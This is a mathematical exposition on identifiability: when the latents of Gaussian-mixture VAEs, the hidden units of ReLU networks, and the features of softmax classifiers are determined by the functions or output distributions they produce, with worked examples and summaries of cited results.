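4. If T keeps points on the same side, it can only slide them parallel to the hyperplane, in proportion to their distance from it. Repeating such a shear moves points arbitrarily far away. This is impossible, because some power of T preserves a normal distribution and hence its ellipsoids of equal density. So T is the identity, and S₁ = S₂.

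5. If T moves points to the other side, then S(z) = S(T(z)) for points z near the hyperplane on one side. S therefore folds the space along the hyperplane, which contradicts injectivity.

The published proof leaves out the shear in step 4. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) adds that a shear other than the identity cannot preserve a Gaussian mixture with positive variance in every direction.

The theorem also covers mixtures with a single component, such as the standard normal latents of an ordinary VAE. If the decoder G is a continuous, injective ReLU or LeakyReLU network, the exact data distribution determines these latents up to a rotation or reflection, because no other affine map preserves their distribution. Since G has an inverse on its range, the features f(x) = G⁻¹(x) are also determined up to a rotation or reflection.

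### From affine maps to individual latents

Kivva and colleagues use two assumptions to separate the latents. First, the latents are independent within each component, so the covariance matrices are diagonal. Second, there are two components between which each latent's variance changes by a different ratio. For example, if two latents have variances (1, 1) in one component and (4, 9) in the other, the ratios are 4 and 9. If the variances were (1, 1) and (4, 4), a rotation would keep both covariance matrices diagonal, and the latents could remain mixed.

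Suppose u = Az + c in distribution, and let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the two components of z. The matching components of u have covariances Σ′₁ = AΣ₁Aᵀ and Σ′₂ = AΣ₂Aᵀ. Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

Σ′₂Σ′₁⁻¹ = A(Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The matrix in brackets is diagonal and contains the variance ratios, so each column of A is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left. That matrix is also diagonal, and its entries are the same ratios in some order. Since the ratios are all different, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, so each column of A has one nonzero entry. The latents are then identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift.

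The same argument works with more than two components if every two latents have different variance ratios for some pair of components. That pair of components can be different for different latents.

The iVAE needs 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable when the means and variances both vary, whereas two unobserved mixture components can be enough here. The iVAE uses most of those values to derive an affine relation for a very general decoder. In this model, the affine relation comes from the piecewise-affine decoder and the Gaussian-mixture latents.

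In 2022, Kivva and colleagues trained MFCVAE, a VAE with Gaussian-mixture latents, 10 times on handwritten digits and compared the latents from different runs. The average MCC was 0.70 with ReLU and 0.69 with LeakyReLU. After the best linear alignment, it rose to 0.91 and 0.94, respectively. The runs agreed fairly well up to an affine map but much less well up to permutation and scaling.

According to Kivva and colleagues, their stronger theorem covers MFCVAE when its covariances are diagonal and the variance ratios differ. The theorem would then predict an MCC near 1 without alignment. However, it assumes an exact fit, and MFCVAE training maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood, using limited data that may not follow the model.

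### Decoders that jump or fold

Wu's theorem allows decoders that are neither continuous nor injective. It requires x and z to have the same number of coordinates and each affine piece of the decoder to be invertible. It replaces continuity and injectivity with three other conditions:

- Applying every piece's affine rule to every component gives Gaussians that are all different.
- Each piece has a boundary in data space at which it is the only piece to start contributing data, or the only one to stop.
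- No affine map except the identity preserves the latent mixture.

The first condition applies to both models, and the other two apply to only one. The second condition can hold even when every data point has several preimages. Wu gives an example of this with a continuous four-piece decoder. Suppose the decoder's latent is an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(3, 4), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

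| Range of z | Rule | Range of x | Image of N(1, 1) | Image of N(3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2 − z | Above 2 | N(1, 1) | N(−1, 4) |
| 0 to 1 | 2 − 2z | 0 to 2 | N(0, 4) | N(−4, 16) |
| 1 to 2 | 4z − 4 | 0 to 4 | N(0, 16) | N(8, 64) |
| Above 2 | z + 2 | Above 4 | N(3, 1) | N(5, 4) |

For x between 0 and 2, two pieces contribute, so the density is a sum of four Gaussians, each with weight ½. Different Gaussian densities are linearly independent, so no other list of Gaussians and weights gives the same density. The second model must therefore produce the same four Gaussians there. Their weights add up to 2, so two pieces contribute in the second model too, and it also has two components.

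Between 2 and 4, N(0, 4) and N(−4, 16) are no longer in the list. Only one piece stopped contributing at x = 2, so these two Gaussians are the images of both latent components under that piece's rule, and together they form an affine copy of the latent mixture. In the second model, two Gaussians also disappear at x = 2, and since it has two components, they must come from a single piece. The two latent distributions are therefore affinely related, and one such boundary is enough to show this.

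Recovering the decoder requires a boundary for every piece. In the example, the piece 2 − z starts at x = 2, and at x = 4 the piece 4z − 4 stops and z + 2 starts. Each boundary matches one piece of G with one piece of G′ and gives an affine map between z and u. Two of these maps could differ only by an affine map that preserves the mixture, which the third condition rules out, so a single affine map relates the two decoders on all their pieces.

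The function |z| shows why the boundaries matter. In the earlier example with means −2, −1 and 3, the data for positive x are a sum of six Gaussians with means −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The pieces −z and z both start at x = 0, so the data don't determine which three Gaussians came from the same piece. The latent means could be −2, −1 and 3, or −2, 1 and 3. The latent distribution is therefore not identifiable, even though the first and third conditions hold.

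Symmetric mixtures cause a different problem. Suppose z is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and let S(z) = −z for z between −1 and 1 and S(z) = z elsewhere. S is injective and preserves the distribution of z, so the decoders S and the identity produce the same data distribution. The theorem for continuous decoders excludes S because S jumps at −1 and 1. Wu's theorem excludes this case because z → −z preserves the mixture, and because the rules z and −z produce the same two Gaussians.

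A mixture has no such symmetry if, for example, its weights all differ and its means do not all lie in one hyperplane, which requires at least n + 1 components. Two components are also enough if their means and covariances are typical. A single normal distribution always has symmetries, so Wu's theorem does not show that the decoder of an ordinary VAE is identifiable.

Neither set of conditions includes the other. An injective decoder always meets Wu's boundary condition, but a weakly injective one may not. One of Wu's examples is the continuous function that equals z below 0, −z from 0 to 1 and z − 2 above 1. Its two boundaries are x = −1, where two pieces start, and x = 0, where two pieces stop.

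For decoders that may be discontinuous, Wu argues that randomly chosen parameters satisfy all three conditions with probability 1. For continuous networks, Wu does not prove this for the boundary condition, but conjectures that violations become rarer as the number of pieces grows. The conjecture does not cover networks that share weights between units. Plain ReLU networks often violate the requirement that every piece be invertible, since an inactive unit can remove a dimension.

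### What remains when a data point has several latents

Without injectivity, one cannot recover the latent vector that produced a data point, even with exact knowledge of the decoder and the latent distribution. In the four-piece example, x = 1 could come from z = 0.5 or z = 1.25. One can recover only the probability of each, which is proportional to the latent density at that value divided by the absolute value of the decoder's slope there. The probabilities are about 63% for z = 0.5 and 37% for z = 1.25.

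These probabilities are identifiable. Wu shows that the affine map between the two models also converts one model's distribution of latents given x into the other's. The average latent given x is therefore identifiable up to the same affine map, so an encoder that computes this average has identifiable features. But the average may not be a plausible latent for that data point. For x = 1, it is about 0.78, which the decoder would map to 0.44 rather than 1.

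Wu requires x and z to have the same number of coordinates, which excludes the usual image model with many pixels and few latents. Kivva and colleagues allow fewer latents than data coordinates, so their theorem still covers models that Wu's does not.

### Components with no variation in some directions

Kivva and colleagues define their model to include degenerate components, which have zero variance in some direction, but their proofs assume that every variance is positive. That assumption is necessary because, in one dimension, a component with zero variance is a single point. A continuous, injective map that leaves values below 1 unchanged and doubles distances above 1 turns the points 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3. Two piecewise-affine decoders can therefore produce the same data, one from each set of points, even though no affine map takes the first set to the second.

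Degenerate components arise if a latent describes an object and stays at a fixed value in pictures that don't contain it. According to Wu, *Identifiability of potentially degenerate Gaussian mixture models with piecewise affine mixing* (Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane, 2026) extends the theory to such mixtures. It keeps the continuous, injective decoder, but adds conditions on the mixture and requires a sparse encoder.

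Sparsity can separate the latents by a counting argument like the one for sparse readouts, with mixture components in place of tasks. Suppose there are three equally common components: both latents vary in the first, only z₁ varies in the second, and only z₂ varies in the third. A latent that does not vary equals zero. On average, 4/3 of the latents are nonzero. If an encoder computes z₁ + z₂ and z₂, the average rises to 5/3, and with z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ it rises to 2. Any invertible mixing that is not just a permutation and scaling increases the average. This holds even if the two latents are dependent in the first component.

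### How restrictive the mixture assumption is

Assuming Gaussian-mixture latents hardly limits which data the model can approximate. With enough components, a Gaussian mixture can approximate any distribution, even if the decoder is the identity. *PDGMM-VAE* (Wei and Sun, 2026) gives each latent its own one-dimensional mixture, which can approximate a wide range of densities. Wei and Sun caution that this flexibility does not by itself guarantee that the model recovers the true sources. For example, five latents with three components each amount to a joint mixture with 243 components and diagonal covariances. The theorem by Kivva and colleagues can apply to this model only if the decoder and the variances meet its conditions.

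The exact Gaussian form of the latent distribution makes the latents identifiable. Suppose z is standard normal and the decoder is a LeakyReLU with slope 0.5 and output x. If the latents could have any distribution, a latent u = x with the identity as its decoder would produce the same data. But the density of u jumps from 0.80 to 0.40 at zero. The density of a finite Gaussian mixture has no jumps, so the theorem excludes this alternative.

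However, a mixture with many narrow components can approximate the jump arbitrarily closely. With the identity as decoder, it gives almost the same data, but its latents are skewed while the original ones are normal, so no affine map makes them even approximately equal. A finite data set cannot rule out such a model unless the number of components is limited. The decoder has the same problem, since a piecewise-affine map with enough pieces can approximate smooth alternatives such as the percentile construction for nonlinear ICA.

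The Gaussian form is also unlikely to hold exactly. A normal distribution is unbounded, for instance, so it can't exactly describe an object's position in a picture. As with the energy-based model, the theorems do not apply to two imperfect fits with different distributions. Kivva and colleagues note that other exponential-family mixtures can replace the Gaussian one if their density is analytic and affine maps keep them within the same family. The latents must still follow the chosen form exactly.

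Wu proves that the result is stable when the model's complexity is limited, including its number of components and pieces, and each condition holds with a fixed margin. If two such models have nearly the same data distribution, their decoders and latent distributions are nearly the same up to a single affine map. The theorem gives no bound on how close the data distributions have to be.

One of Wu's calculations shows how much the margin can matter. The latent is a mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), and a rival decoder changes the sign of every latent outside the interval from −1 to 1 before decoding. To choose the true decoder in roughly 84% of trials, a likelihood-ratio test needs about 29 observations when the mixture weights are 0.66 and 0.34, but about 29,000 when they are 0.505 and 0.495, which makes the mixture almost symmetric.

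## Recovering the hidden units of a ReLU network from its function

The theorems so far treat the feature extractor as a function of the input and ignore the weights inside it. A stricter question is whether the function also determines every hidden unit. At best, it determines them up to order and a positive scale for each unit, since reordering the units, or rescaling one and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, leaves the function unchanged. In this section, a setting of the weights is identifiable if every other setting with the same architecture and function differs from it only in these two ways. Any other change to the weights that preserves the function is called a hidden symmetry. The same architecture can have both identifiable and non-identifiable settings.

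### Reading one hidden layer from its kinks

Let r be the ReLU function, and take the network

f(x) = r(x + 1) + 2r(x) − 4r(x − 1).

Suppose a ReLU network with one input and three hidden units computes a function whose graph has kinks at −1, 0 and 1. From left to right the slopes are 0, 1, 3 and −1, so the slope changes by 1, 2 and −4. Up to scaling, a kink at k where the slope changes by s can come only from s·r(x − k) or the reversed unit s·r(k − x), where r is the ReLU function. The kinks therefore determine each unit up to scaling, except for whether it is active to the left or right of its kink.

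The slope at the far left settles them. There, s·r(x − k) is flat, while a reversed unit has slope −s. The actual slope is 0, and no selection from 1, 2 and −4 adds up to 0, so no unit is reversed and the network is identifiable. If the last weight were −2 instead of −4, one could reverse the second and third units together:

r(x + 1) + 2r(x) − 2r(x − 1) = r(x + 1) + 2r(−x) − 2r(1 − x) + 2.

The ReLU function r satisfies r(t) − r(−t) = t, so reversing the sign of a unit's pre-activation z subtracts vz from the output, where v is the unit's outgoing weight. A group of units can therefore be reversed together whenever their vz terms sum to a constant, because the output bias can absorb it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and the pre-activations x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, all with outgoing weight 1.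 These sum to −4, so reversing all three units and lowering the output bias from −6 to −10 leaves the function unchanged.

Ramakrishnan shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no other hidden symmetries once three redundancies are removed: units with outgoing weight 0, units whose incoming weights are all 0, and units whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other, which can be merged into one.

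The proof subtracts one network from another with the same function, which gives a larger network that is zero everywhere. As in the earlier proof of linear independence, no unit of this network can have a hyperplane to itself, because no other unit could cancel its kink. Once units with the same hyperplane and direction are merged, each remaining unit must have a partner with the same hyperplane and the opposite direction. The kinks of such a pair cancel only if the two units add up to a linear function. A dense set of weights has no hidden symmetries, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove any that exist.

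The identity for LeakyReLU with slope α is h(t) − h(−t) = (1 + α)t. Two units with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights therefore merge into a linear function. With two such pairs,

h(a·x) − h(−a·x) + h(b·x) − h(−b·x) = (1 + α)(a + b)·x.

The function depends only on the sum a + b, so the weight vectors a and b can change continuously without affecting it as long as their sum stays fixed. The four units can't be recovered from kinks in the function because their individual kinks cancel when the units are added. Ramakrishnan's argument uses only the kink at zero, so it also applies to LeakyReLU. Reversing a LeakyReLU unit subtracts (1 + α)vz instead of vz, but the condition for reversing a group of units is the same.

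### How kinks reveal the layers

In a deeper network, a first-layer unit still bends the function along a hyperplane. A second-layer unit bends it where its own pre-activation is zero, but this pre-activation is only piecewise affine. Its zero set is a "bent hyperplane", which changes direction where it crosses a first-layer kink. For example, take

f(x₁, x₂) = r(r(x₁) + 2r(x₂) − 2).

The second-layer unit's pre-activation is zero along a path made of three connected pieces: the half-line x₁ = 2 for negative x₂, the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the half-line x₂ = 1 for negative x₁. The path bends at (2, 0), where it crosses the first-layer kink x₂ = 0, and at (0, 1), where it crosses the first-layer kink x₁ = 0.

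Someone who knew only f could tell the layers apart at (2, 0), where three pieces of kink meet: the vertical half-line, the segment, and the part of the line x₂ = 0 to the right. To the left of the point, the second-layer unit is inactive, so f is zero and has no kink along the rest of the line x₂ = 0. The two pieces that border this zero region therefore belong to the second-layer unit, and the third belongs to the first-layer unit. If another second-layer unit were active around (2, 0), f would normally have a kink along x₂ = 0 on both sides of the point. Four pieces would then meet, and the two that form a straight line would belong to the first-layer unit.

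The same picture also gives the weights. The segment lies on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, so the second-layer unit's two weights and its bias are proportional to 1, 2 and −2. On the vertical half-line, x₂ has no effect, so the first-layer unit that depends on x₂ must be inactive when x₂ is negative, which means its weight on x₂ is positive.

### Identifiable settings for almost every architecture

Rolnick and Kording used this geometry to reconstruct networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). They assume that the kinks are visible in the function and that the kinks of any two units in neighbouring layers cross. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* points out that their argument rules out only other networks that satisfy the same assumptions. The argument also does not determine the directions of the units in the last hidden layer, and Ramakrishnan's three-unit example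 shows that different directions can give the same function.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose layers never get wider, with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer. They proved that each such architecture has an open set of weight settings that are identifiable among "generic" settings. Generic weights avoid coincidences that random weights have probability zero of producing, such as exact cancellation between units. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter Identifiability of a Deep Feedforward ReLU Neural Network*, gave conditions on the weights for identifiability in the same kind of architecture. These conditions cover some networks that Phuong and Lampert's result does not.

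Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input, and constructed parameter settings meant to have no hidden symmetries. In their experiments with random initial weights, hidden symmetries seemed to become more common with depth and rarer with width. But *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* finds a gap in the construction. Two kinks may cross at a point where every unit in a later layer is inactive. The function is constant there, so the crossing cannot be detected from the function.

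The 2026 paper closes the gap and drops the restriction on how the widths change. It proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that are identifiable among all settings, including non-generic ones. "Most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem does not show that most weight settings are identifiable, and the paper leaves open how large the identifiable set is.

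The proof has five steps:

1. Build each layer so that its kinks do not cross one another in a chosen region of its inputs, and so that at least one unit is active for every input in a fixed bounded set. Later layers then cannot conceal the kinks of earlier ones.

2. Choose the next layer so that each of its kinks crosses every kink of the layer before.

3. Record which kink turns at which crossing. The function alone determines this record for generic weights, so any other generic network with the same function must have the same order of layers. Rolnick and Kording's method then recovers the weights, except for the directions in the last hidden layer.

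4. Suppose one could reverse some units in the last hidden layer. This would add a linear function whose coefficients are a product of weight matrices. For generic weights the product is not zero, so the network's function would change.

5. The non-generic settings have fewer dimensions than the full weight space, so their functions have too few dimensions to match those of a whole open set. Remove the settings whose functions also have a non-generic version, and an open set remains.

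The set of functions that such an architecture can compute therefore has as many dimensions as there are weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, so its set of functions has 10 dimensions.

The proof fails when a hidden layer has only one unit. Later units then depend on the input only through a single number, so their kinks cannot cross. The paper conjectures that some architectures of this kind have no identifiable parameter settings.

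Non-generic weights can also make it impossible to tell from the function which layer a kink comes from. One of the paper's examples is the function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), which has three kinks that all start at the point (1, 0). For each of the three, there is a network with two hidden layers in which that kink comes from the first layer and the other two from the second.

### Hidden symmetries with two hidden layers

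*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes all the hidden symmetries of generic networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first is no wider than the input. The outputs of the first layer then take every combination of nonnegative values, so the signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine what its units can do. A generic network is non-identifiable exactly when its second layer has one of these sign patterns:

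| Signs in the second layer | Effect | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Some unit has only negative weights and a negative bias | The unit is never active | All its weights, as long as it stays inactive |
| Some unit has only positive weights and a positive bias | The unit is always active, so it adds no kink | Its bias, if the output bias compensates |
| Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and its other weights and bias are negative | The second layer conceals that first-layer unit's kink | The position of the concealed kink |

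The network r(r(x₁) − r(x₂) − 1) has the third pattern. Its output is positive only where x₁ is greater than 1, so the kink of r(x₁) at x₁ = 0 does not appear in the output. The network r(r(x₁ + 2) − r(x₂) − 3) computes the same function with the kink at x₁ = −2. For the input (4, 1), for example, both networks give 2. The kink could be anywhere up to x₁ = 1 without changing the function, as long as the outer bias is adjusted to match.

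If the second layer has only one unit, the concealed kink can also turn. The network r(r(x₁ − x₂) − r(−x₂) − 1) computes the same function, but its concealed kink lies along the line x₁ = x₂. If the second layer has two or more units, the concealed kink can move but not turn, because each of those units has a visible kink parallel to it.

The sign patterns also show how common hidden symmetries are. Suppose each hidden layer has two units and every sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two weights and bias of a second-layer unit all have the same sign with probability 1/4. The probability that this happens in neither unit is 9/16. Subtracting 1/32 for the third pattern leaves 53% of settings identifiable. The figure rises to 85% with five units in each layer and 99% with ten. But with two units in the first layer and ten in the second, it is only 6%, since each additional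 second-layer unit is another chance for all of a unit's signs to match.

For this class of networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two generic networks compute the same function. Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough to extend the method to deeper networks. The paper constructs three layers in which each neighbouring pair is identifiable but the three together are not, because the first layer limits which values reach the third.

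### Units that are necessary but not determined

Hidden symmetries can persist even when a network has no superfluous units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* shows this with networks in which two units in the last hidden layer are always active. These units are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so one can mix them slightly and undo the mixing in the output weights. The affine ambiguity of final-layer features can therefore also occur in a hidden layer.

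The paper compares dimensions to show that no smaller network has the same function. It calculates that the functions near this setting have two dimensions fewer than the architecture allows, while removing a unit eliminates at least three. However, the calculation omits the two units' biases, which can also shift if the output biases compensate. The true loss is four dimensions, so the comparison fails for some of the narrowest architectures. A construction with a single always-active unit avoids the problem, because only that unit's bias can shift and the loss is one dimension.

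### A complete set of symmetries from many-valued logic

The results above compare networks with the same architecture. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) also allows the architectures to differ. For example, r(1 − r(1 − x)) and r(x) − r(x − 1) both limit x to the range from 0 to 1, but the first network has two hidden layers and the second has one, so no change within a single layer can turn one into the other.

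Łukasiewicz logic extends true and false to all values between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), ¬x = 1 − x.

ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and with inputs and output between 0 and 1, compute exactly the functions that formulas in infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic can express. Chang proved that the logic's axioms are enough to derive any formula from any other with the same truth function. Zhang and Bölcskei conclude that, under a mild condition that excludes degenerate networks, two networks have the same function exactly when a finite number of these axiom steps lead from one to the other. Additional axioms extend the result to rational and real weights.

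Some axioms describe familiar changes. The axiom x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, for instance, reorders units. Others affect several layers at once, such as

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

In terms of ReLU, the axiom becomes r(x − y) + y = r(y − x) + x, where both sides equal the larger of x and y. Setting t = x − y turns this into the identity r(t) − r(−t) = t. For tanh networks, by contrast, Vlačić and Bölcskei had already shown that all symmetries act within single layers and come from tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

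A complete set of steps does not show whether a particular network is identifiable. The intermediate formulas in a derivation may not correspond to networks.

### What carries over to LeakyReLU

The geometry of kinks also works for LeakyReLU, because a first-layer unit's slope still changes at its kink. In the example with r(x₁) + 2r(x₂) − 2, replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU with α = 0.1 turns the vertical half-line into part of the line x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 2. This part still meets the segment at an angle, and the change of direction shows which side of x₂ = 0 has the larger slope.

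LeakyReLU also removes the main causes of hidden symmetries. No unit is inactive for any input, so for generic weights every kink remains visible in the output. Suppose the layers never get wider and the weight matrices have full rank. Then each layer is surjective, so every later unit switches slope somewhere, and none of the three sign patterns in the table causes a hidden symmetry. For example, in h(h(x₁) − h(x₂) − 1), the kink at x₁ = 0 is visible near the origin, where the slope in x₁ changes from 0.01 to 0.1.

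This suggests that LeakyReLU networks of this shape are easier to identify, but the 2026 theorems about individual settings of deep networks are for ReLU. The logical approach applies only indirectly. Writing h(t) as r(t) − αr(−t) converts a LeakyReLU network into a ReLU network, but the axioms may then lead to networks that have no LeakyReLU version of the same size.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove for both activations that reordering and positive scaling are the only quasianalytic maps on the weight space that preserve the network's function at every setting of the weights. A quasianalytic map is a smooth map determined everywhere by its derivatives at one point. The result does not exclude hidden symmetries, which exist only in parts of the weight space. For instance, moving a concealed kink preserves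 the function only when the second layer's weights and biases have the right signs.

### Why these theorems are separate from those on final-layer features

Two networks can have the same final features but different hidden units. For example, in the feature r(r(x₁) − r(x₂) − 1), where r is the ReLU, the outer ReLU outputs zero near x₁ = 0, which hides the kink in r(x₁). Shifting that kink slightly and adjusting the outer bias to compensate leaves the feature the same for every input. A theorem that identifies only the final features therefore cannot identify the hidden units that compute them.

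Determining the hidden units does not always determine the features. Suppose the last hidden layer has outputs u(x), and a linear layer turns them into features f(x) = W u(x) before the softmax. The score for label y is then g(y)·W u(x), where g(y) is the label's vector. Even if the function fixes every unit in u, it fixes only the products of W with the label vectors, so the features and label vectors can still be rotated together without changing the scores.

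If the features are the outputs of the last ReLU layer, a theorem about hidden units can give the stronger conclusion that they are determined up to order and positive scale. The theorem can apply because the log-odds of a softmax classifier are the output of a ReLU network, and the kinks in that output can determine the features. Two labels can be enough, whereas the softmax theorem needs at least n + 1 labels for n features.

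This is consistent with the softmax theorem. A mixture such as 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ bends along the kinks of both units, which a single ReLU unit in the same layer generally cannot do. A network with an extra linear layer can compute the mixture, and the softmax theorem covers such networks. The theorems about identifiable settings exclude them by fixing the architecture.

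## Nearly equal distributions and retrained networks

Separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same output distribution. The theorem on softmax classifiers therefore matters in practice only if a small difference between two networks' distributions implies that their features are almost linearly related. This implication holds for some measures of the difference but not for others.

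The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x it is

KL = Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x)),

where the sum is over all labels y. Averaged over inputs, it is zero only if the two networks give the same probabilities. Cross-entropy training minimises the KL divergence between the data distribution and the network's, so one might hope that a small value is enough.

### Small KL divergence with unrelated features

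Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the features of two networks can be far from linearly related however small the KL divergence between the networks' distributions.

The problem comes from labels with tiny probabilities. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, one network gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "truck" 10⁻⁹, and another swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.000007, because each label's contribution is weighted by its probability. But the log-odds of dog against truck are 6.9 in one network and −6.9 in the other, and the softmax theorem derives the features from log-odds.

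The proof constructs two networks. In the first, every label vector g(y) has length ρ, and each input's features are closer in direction to the correct label's vector than to any other label's. The second network uses the same label vectors but assigns them to different labels. Each input's features move with its label's vector, keeping their length and their angle to that vector. As ρ grows, both networks assign the correct label a probability closer to 1, and the KL divergence between their distributions goes to zero. The features don't depend on ρ, so the two networks' features get no closer to being linearly related.

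Four labels and two features are enough to see this. Suppose the labels are equally common and all inputs with the same label have the same features:

| Label | f(x) | f′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each network, let a label's vector be ρ times the features of its inputs. For an input with label a, the first network gives the four labels the scores ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second gives them ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. The average KL divergence between their label distributions is 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.0005 for ρ = 10 and 0.00000004 for ρ = 20. Yet no matrix turns f′ into f. Such a matrix would have to send (1, 0) to itself and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which is impossible because a linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

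Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely two sets of features are linearly related. It finds a weighted sum of each network's features such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. Networks with n features each have n canonical correlations, whose mean is 1 only if the features are affinely related. In the example, f₁ − f₂ equals f′₁ − f′₂ for every input, while f₁ + f₂ and f′₁ + f′₂ are uncorrelated. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 for every ρ.

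In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001 or less.

The same construction shows that, when every input has a single correct label, two networks can both have a cross-entropy training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have unrelated features. Lowering the loss therefore does not, by itself, make the features from separate training runs more similar.

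The 2025 paper also looks for nearly equal distributions with dissimilar features in trained networks, using ResNet-18 classifiers with two features trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The pair shows that equally good classifiers can arrange their features differently. It does not show that training produces nearly equal distributions with dissimilar features, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is not small.

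Larger networks seem to learn more similar features when retrained. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, using 20 random starts for each width. Wider networks had more similar features across starts, and their distributions were closer by a new distance based on the variance of differences in log-probability. If two networks with n features are a distance ε apart, the dissimilarity of their features is at most 2nε, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. With two features, the bound is informative only for ε below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

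### The logit distance

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proposed a simpler distance. It compares the scores f(x)·g(y), also called logits, directly. Since adding the same vector to every g(y) leaves the probabilities unchanged, one can first shift the label vectors so that they sum to zero. Let u(x) be the list of scores for all K labels. The squared logit distance is

d² = average over x of |u(x) − u′(x)|².

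After the shift, each score equals the label's log-probability minus the average log-probability over all labels. The distance therefore depends only on the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. Unlike the KL divergence, it gives an unlikely label as much weight as a likely one. In the example with four labels, two of the scores each differ by ρ between the two distributions for every input, so d² = 2ρ². This grows as the KL divergence approaches zero.

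A small logit distance does guarantee similar features. If μ is the nth largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the scores, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(nμ).

The scores vary in at most n directions, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. The bound requires μ to be positive. It follows in four steps:

1. The scores u′(x) are a linear function of f′(x). The best affine prediction of u(x) from f′(x) therefore has an average squared error of at most d².

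2. Replace the features f by the n weighted sums that CCA finds, each scaled to variance 1. If r_i is the ith canonical correlation, the best prediction of the ith sum from f′(x) has a squared error of 1 − r_i².

3. The scores u(x) are a linear function of these sums, plus a constant. Converting errors in the sums into errors in the scores multiplies the total squared error by at least μ, so μ Σ(1 − r_i²) ≤ d².

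4. Each r_i is between 0 and 1, so 1 − r_i is at most 1 − r_i². Dividing by nμ gives the bound.

For example, with two features, μ = 1 and d² = 0.1, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.95. The bound doesn't depend on the networks' overall confidence, because doubling every score in both networks multiplies both d² and μ by 4 and leaves the bound unchanged. In the four-label example, μ = ρ² and the bound is 0 for every ρ, which is correct but uninformative.

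CCA has a weakness as a measure of equivalence because it can find a perfect linear relation between the features and another between the label vectors even if the two relations are incompatible, in which case the distributions differ. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a second measure from the matrix in the softmax theorem. They pick a reference label and n other labels, compute A = L⁻¹L′, and average |f(x) − A f′(x)|² over all inputs and all such choices of labels. If every choice makes L invertible, this average is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal.

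The square root of this average is at most √(2n/(K − 1)) · d/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value among all the matrices L. The guarantee is therefore weak if some label differences are almost linearly dependent, even when the diversity condition holds.

### Why the KL divergence gives such a weak guarantee

One can still get from the KL divergence to the logit distance if no probability is too small. If both networks give every label a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

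2 KL ≤ d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) KL.

The left inequality needs no lower limit on the probabilities. It means that networks with nearly equal scores always have a small KL divergence.

The right-hand inequality is needed to show that the features stay similar, but its constant is very large. For τ = 0.001, log τ is −6.91 and its square is 47.7, so the constant is 4 × 47.7/0.001, or about 190,000. The inequality therefore guarantees that d² is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000005. Since K probabilities add up to 1, τ can't exceed 1/K. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, this makes the constant at least 23 million, and it is larger in practice because real models give many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000.

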